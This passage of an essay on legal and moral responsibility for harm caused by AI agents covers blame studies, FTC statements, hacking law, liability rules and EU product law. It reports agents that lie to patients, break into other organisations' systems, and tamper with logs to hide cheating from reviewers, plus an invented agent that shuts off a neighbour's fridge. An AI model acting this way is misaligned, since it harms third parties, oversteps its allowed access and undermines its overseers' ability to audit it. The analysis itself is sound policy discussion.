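People seem to blame whoever chose the method. They treat the AI much like a tool when the user gives it exact orders, but not when it picks the crime itself. They also hold humans more accountable than AIs, however. The man who chose hacking received 94 points, while the AI that made the same choice received 74.

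The drop from 87 to 50 is reasonable if the user really had no idea what might happen, but it also gives users an incentive to be vague. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give a machine a general goal instead of explicit rules. Someone who wants a shady result therefore has reason to say only "make money", both because it feels better and because onlookers will blame him less.

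In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the story included a developer who had failed to run security tests. People blamed the user less than in the earlier experiment, even though this user had also left the AI unsupervised. They blamed the AI about as much as before. People rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. This suggests that people consider parties other than the user when reminded that a developer exists.

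In a further experiment that came closer to changing only the description, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI in the story into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but the average blame for him fell from 50 to 28. People apparently find it harder to see the role of the person who started a chain of events when the story mentions more machinery. A company could produce the same effect with an accurate diagram of its system. However, the two averages come from different experiments with different participants, so some of the drop may reflect who took part.

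Older results are mixed. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blamed AI about as much as they blamed humans or companies. The odd exception was that people blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when harm was avoided by luck. Stuart and Kneer's favoured guess is that people want to avoid a responsibility gap. When someone has been hurt, people may look for a human who can answer for it.

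All these experiments measure what strangers think about short invented stories. They don't establish who deserves the blame. A juror who hears two weeks of evidence may be less easily swayed, but newspaper readers and managers often have little more than a brief account to go on.

### Putting a name on it

Experts who advise companies mostly share Bryson's view. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy, put this statement to a panel of AI experts: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who replied agreed and 17% disagreed. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the failure he expects: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, saying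 that such governance doesn't necessarily fail.

This is the opinion of 29 people the organisers chose, about a statement that can mean two things. Someone could agree with it because an agent can't take the blame, or disagree because managers should plan for software that chooses its own steps. An earlier round suggests that many experts may believe both. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of the panel thought in 2025 that holding such systems accountable would require new management approaches, while 25% resisted the idea, some warning against "AI exceptionalism".

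The organisers recommend naming an accountable human for every decision, and also holding responsible the developers, the deploying company and whoever decided what the system was for. SmarterArticles points out that putting a name on a form is much easier than following the other recommendations. If a bank names one of the employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, it will have followed the first recommendation but created a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they have little control over.

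ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes a better rule from Donna Wilczek, a software executive: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The article adds that the named owner must have the authority to change or suspend the system. By that test, the two branch managers couldn't own the loan software, despite their rank.

### Which people

"People are responsible" rules out the machine and leaves everyone else. To choose among them, we can ask who could have changed what happened, who knew about the danger or could easily have found out, and who gained from taking the risk. The dental practice, whose agent lied to some patients and texted others who had opted out, shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that a receptionist was officially supervising the agent, and that the company selling it had seen similar lies in its tests:

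| | Control | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Could stop the agent, if she noticed | Saw only that the appointments were full | None |
| Manager | Set the goal and gave access to the records | Knew that nobody would read the messages first | Three more paid appointments |
| Company selling the agent | Could require approval for new messages | Had seen similar lies in tests | A monthly fee |
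| Developer of the model | Chose what training rewards | Knew that models sometimes lie to finish tasks | A fee for each use |

The receptionist is closest to the mistake but is the least responsible by every measure. The company that sells the agent bears most of the responsibility, because it knew about this particular danger and could have prevented it for every customer at once. The manager shares the responsibility, because she could have kept the opted-out patients' numbers from the agent without understanding anything about AI. If the company had warned her about the lies and she had switched off the approval step to save time, most of the responsibility would be hers.

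Control should count for most when we assign blame, since it is unfair to condemn people for what they couldn't affect. But control includes earlier decisions, such as connecting the agent to the records. Blame should also depend on whether a person was free to use the control he had. The recruiting director could overrule the software, but a junior colleague with the same button might reasonably fear for her job if she used it.

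If blame depends only on what a company knew, companies benefit from not looking for problems. OpenAI, for example, didn't run the monitoring software that could have warned it about the attack on Hugging Face. Blame should therefore also depend on what a company could have found out at a reasonable cost. A small dental practice can't test a language model, but its supplier can, and the practice can ask for the results.

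Benefiting from a risk is a poor reason to blame someone, since a pensioner with shares in the company that sold the agent has done nothing wrong. But it is a good reason to make someone pay, because a company that keeps the profits from a risk and leaves strangers with the losses has little reason to reduce that risk. So the people who pay need not be the people we blame. There may be nobody to blame at the hospital that missed the tumour, but the patient will still need money for her treatment.

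## How the law treats AI as a tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, he was asked about the OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health site. The broadcaster CNA quotes him as saying that he would continue to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he was chairman. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

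Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, quotes him at more length. He mentioned a joke about a man who types "go hack that website" and is astonished when the computer reports that it has done so. He conceded that "agentic AI" could be a useful name for a new tool, but said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

Ferguson used the hammer analogy to warn technology companies, though people often use it to argue for leaving them alone. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the institute that reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

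### What the records show

Ferguson said at the same event that audit trails had shown agents following instructions in "a lot of these circumstances". He named no case in the remarks that CNA and Townhall report, but anyone can compare his claim with what the companies have published.

Treating AI as a tool fits Anthropic's incidents best. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a reprinted law-firm alert, explains that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. A model that mistook a real company for a practice target and attacked it may have been following its instructions exactly.

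The claim fits the Hugging Face attack only in part, since the agents picked that target themselves. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that the agents had also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). No published record shows anyone telling them to do that. Regulators who want to rely on audit trails also have a problem if an agent can alter the logs they would use as evidence.

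The Australian case, which the question was about, fits worst. OpenAI says it asked for spending figures on skin medicines.

Ferguson could reply that an agent pursuing an assigned goal is always carrying out instructions, whatever steps it picks. That would make his claim true of every case, but it would no longer distinguish a man who orders a burglary from a man who orders a report. He doesn't need the claim anyway, because people can be liable for harm that nobody ordered. For example, a builder who leaves a ladder against a busy wall can be liable when the wind blows it onto someone.

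### The same comparison in the Rytr case

Two years earlier, Ferguson had used the tool framing to defend a developer, Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce consumer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving customers the means to publish fake reviews, and the company agreed to stop offering reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, quotes his objection to treating a generative AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

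In December 2025, the FTC, chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside. It reasoned that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself, or that it knew or had reason to know its customers would break the law. The White House had also told the FTC to look for old orders that burdened AI companies too heavily.

His two positions are consistent, because Rytr's customers were using the tool in one case and OpenAI was using it in the other, to test its own models. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, applies the Rytr argument to agents. It compares making developers liable for hacking to making a carmaker pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. That is a fair comparison for the hackers in the headline, who were people pretending to be officials. It fits less well when an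 agent does something its user didn't ask for, because a getaway car goes where the driver steers it. If a self-driving car committed a crime while running an errand for its owner, the police would want to speak to the manufacturer.

The hammer comparison doesn't make clear who is responsible when a customer runs the agent and the agent chooses the harmful step. In the dental practice described earlier, the manager was using the agent, but she never asked it to lie about an X-ray. The reasoning in Rytr could still apply to the company that sold her the agent, because that company had seen similar lies in its tests and so had reason to know the agent might tell them.

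In July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement on when AI companies may be deceiving their customers. As DiResta explains, it starts from the way companies advertise their systems, as tools that produce the best output they can. Customers therefore expect honest results, and a company that secretly steers the output towards some other objective may be deceiving them. A wrong answer alone would not be deception. On this approach, a seller who calls its product a tool promises that it will serve the customer's purposes.

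### The intent problem

Ferguson thinks existing law is enough for now, but Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee on 30 September that it has a gap. Derek Johnson (2026) reports Ohm's thought experiment in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long reports on the Hugging Face attack would make them read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

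The replacement matters because of what prosecutors must prove. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department guidance that Johnson cites, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known whose servers they were. American courts can also convict a company of a crime that an employee commits in the course of his work and partly for the company's benefit, so his intention could count as the company's.

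With an AI agent, the intent required for the crime may not belong to anyone a court can convict. A court can convict OpenAI's staff, but they didn't choose to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agents did choose to, and some wrote that doing so was out of bounds, but no court can convict them.

This problem doesn't arise when somebody orders the crime. A man who tells an AI agent to break into his rival's email intends the access, just as he would intend the theft if he trained a monkey to steal the laptop.

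Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, disagreed. He argued that the first company whose agent did this could say it hadn't known, but that no company could say that after the third or fourth case. His argument is persuasive on carelessness but weaker on intent. A company may know that one of its agents will probably break into a computer this year without knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular computer tonight. Lawyers usually call this recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk.

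*AI Gone Rogue* suggests that a company which switched off safeguards while leaving its models connected could face charges under a provision of the act that does mention recklessness. But that provision covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

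FBI Director Kash Patel seems to accept the limit. He told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

A civil case may test the question sooner. On 29 September a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not asking for money. California's law fits agents better than the federal wording does because it also covers people who *cause* a computer to be accessed, though those people must still do so knowingly. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

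Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed changing the federal law through the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. That would solve Ohm's problem for developers, because prosecutors could prove that people were careless instead of having to prove an intention that no person had. The part about operators looks less settled. In MeriTalk's summary, it applies to someone who knowingly runs an agent "that recklessly causes" damage. If the final text used that wording, a court would have to decide what it means for software to be reckless, and would again face the problem of states of mind.

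### One broken fridge under four rules

Hawley describes his approach as making companies pay for faulty products, but his bill depends on fault, meaning that somebody did something wrong. Liu reports that Ohm urged senators to go further and consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a person has to pay for a harm even if he took every reasonable precaution.

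An invented case shows how much depends on the choice. An ice-cream shop uses an AI agent to cut its electricity bill. The agent finds that the building's control panel also runs the pharmacy next door and still has its factory password. It logs in and switches off the pharmacy's fridge every night. Insulin worth €8,000 spoils, and a customer who injects some of it ends up in hospital. The developer had tested the agent for three months and never saw it enter anyone else's system.

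| Rule | What someone has to prove | Likely result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | A person intended the unauthorised access | No conviction |
| Negligence | The developer took too little care, and this caused the injury | Pays nothing if the testing was thorough |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and this caused the injury | Probably pays the patient |
| Strict liability for agents | The agent caused the injury | Pays |

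Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents, and the shopkeeper could also be liable under it if he knew the panel was shared. Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The patient doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, only that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and most people expect an electricity-saving program not to affect the neighbours' insulin. In the United States, she would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, raised this condition at a panel discussion covered in *Panel* (Keith, 2026).

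Strict liability doesn't always make companies take more precautions. Suppose that 50,000 shops use the agent, and that each year, at one shop in 10,000, it does €8,000 of damage to a neighbour's property. That is five accidents and €40,000 of damage a year. A safeguard that prevented all five would cost €100,000 a year. A court would probably not call the developer negligent for not buying it, since it costs more than the harm it prevents, so the five neighbours would bear their own losses. Under strict liability the developer would pay them the €40,000 and still not buy the safeguard.

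But the developer would have to add 80 cents a year to each shop's subscription, so the people who benefit from the agent would pay for the damage it does. The developer would also have a reason to look for a €10,000 safeguard that no judge had thought of. Under a negligence rule, a company mainly needs the precautions that a court is likely to expect, and courts know much less about AI agents than the people who build them do.

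Critics usually object that strict liability discourages useful inventions. RedState makes this argument against the Hawley bill, and Ferguson worried in his Rytr dissent about strangling a technology "in its cradle". The objection is somewhat persuasive where one accident could bankrupt a small firm, but less so for an 80-cent surcharge. Keith's panel discussed compulsory insurance modeled on American nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, and the law caps their liability.

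### Rules against "the AI did it"

In one Canadian case, a company tried to blame its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

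In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one page of its site more than another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, or C$812.02 in total.

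Here the tool framing worked as its defenders would hope. Because the chatbot was only a part of the website, the airline couldn't shift responsibility to it. But the ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers also had to find that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That was easy because the correct rule was one click away. The developer of the electricity agent could make a much stronger case for having taken reasonable care. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

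Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to everyone from the developer to the user, so it doesn't decide which of them should pay.

AB 316 leaves every other defence alone, and it expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In a Californian court, the ice-cream agent's developer could not offer the defence that the agent switched off the fridge by itself. The developer could still argue that three months of tests gave no hint that this would happen, which is close to the same defence. The bill therefore does not make anyone pay for an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

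Companies can also shift the cost by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. In the law firm's view, lawmakers are expanding companies' liability while suppliers are shedding their own. Such a clause may determine whether the shop can recover its costs from the developer, but it can't remove the patient's claims, because she never signed it.

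### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's new law on defective products, the Product Liability Directive adopted in October 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Under the previous directive, which dates from 1985, lawyers argued for decades about whether software was a product. The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

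The new directive also treats updates differently from the old law. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, which is reasonable for a hammer that somebody damaged later. But the manufacturer can't use that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing security update that was within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, even if the company never sends one. So if the ice-cream agent had worked properly until an update in March introduced a fault, the developer would be as liable as if it had sold the agent with that fault. Zittrain observed that makers keep control of tethered devices after selling them, and the directive in effect makes that control a reason to keep them liable.

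The directive also requires a court deciding whether a product was defective to consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Andreas Matthias thought it unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for what its machine learned after the sale. The directive determines only who pays for the harm, so a court can hold the manufacturer liable without finding that anyone was to blame.

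An injured person also gets help with proof. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can make a similar presumption when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The patient wouldn't have to explain how a neural network came to log in to a control panel.

The protection has limits. In the fridge case, the patient can claim for her injury, but the pharmacy can't claim for its €8,000 of insulin, because the directive compensates only individuals, and not for property they use exclusively for work. Hugging Face would get nothing under it for the same reason. The night nurse whom nobody phoned would also get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover losing the chance of a job. A manufacturer also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the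 scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, though member states may remove that defence.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states have to write the rules into national law by the same date. The German government approved a bill to do this in December 2025. A directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country is late, a patient there can't sue a software company on the directive alone and has to hope that the judge can interpret existing national law consistently with it.

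### Borrowing from employees and animals

Some lawyers would rather adapt the law about people who act for others. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the dental practice's receptionist lies to patients to fill appointments, the practice has to compensate them, even if the manager chose her carefully and told her to be honest. A court could treat the AI agent like the receptionist and make the practice pay, regardless of what the manager foresaw.

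An employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee did wrong, which for most wrongs means acting intentionally or carelessly. In 2024, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way to avoid having to prove either for software. A court would compare what the software did with what a reasonable person would have done, and ignore whatever went on inside it. Software that switched off a pharmacy's fridge, for example, would fail this test because a reasonable person would not do that.

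A court would then have to decide who the employer is. The receptionist works for the practice, but an agent may run on a developer's model, inside a vendor's product, on a customer's account. Employees also have reasons to behave that software lacks, such as wages, reputation and fear of dismissal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, who studies AI and law, argues that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that act so fast and make decisions people can't easily interpret.

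American agency law, by contrast, currently seems settled in treating programs as tools and holding the user responsible first. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary for judges, states that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. Ferguson assigned responsibility to the developers only because in his cases they were also the users.

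A 2026 proposal from Harvard uses old rules about animals as its model. Animals have long posed the same problem as AI agents, because they choose their own actions and can't pay for the damage. In the common law of England and the United States, the keeper of a wild animal is traditionally liable for the injuries it causes, however careful he was. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if he knew, or in some places should have known, that this particular animal was dangerous. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence.

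The cybersecurity executive Jack Nelson had something like this in mind when he described a tiger whose owner puts no lock on the cage, in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. The traditional rule is stricter than his example, because the owner of an escaped tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage had an excellent lock.

Courts could apply the distinction to AI by asking what a system can do. A program that suggests recipes would be like a spaniel, while a model that its developer has trained to break into computers looks more like a tiger. Kajunju's argument that no company can claim ignorance after the third or fourth hack is close to the rule for dogs. This approach avoids Ohm's problem because it doesn't require proof that the developer intended anything, and it doesn't require courts to treat software as a person.

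When one copy of a model breaks into a computer, that is evidence about every copy of the same model, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs. The developer is also far more likely to hear of the break-in than a shopkeeper with one subscription. Under the rule for dogs, that knowledge would make the developer liable for later accidents, while the shopkeeper might escape liability unless someone had warned him. After an update, they would also have to argue about whether it was still the same model.

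The rules for animals hold the keeper liable, meaning the person who has charge of the animal, who is often but not always its owner. By analogy, the provider of a hosted AI agent is arguably its keeper even when a customer gives the instructions, because the agent runs on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home would be its keeper instead, since the company that trained it can no longer take it back.
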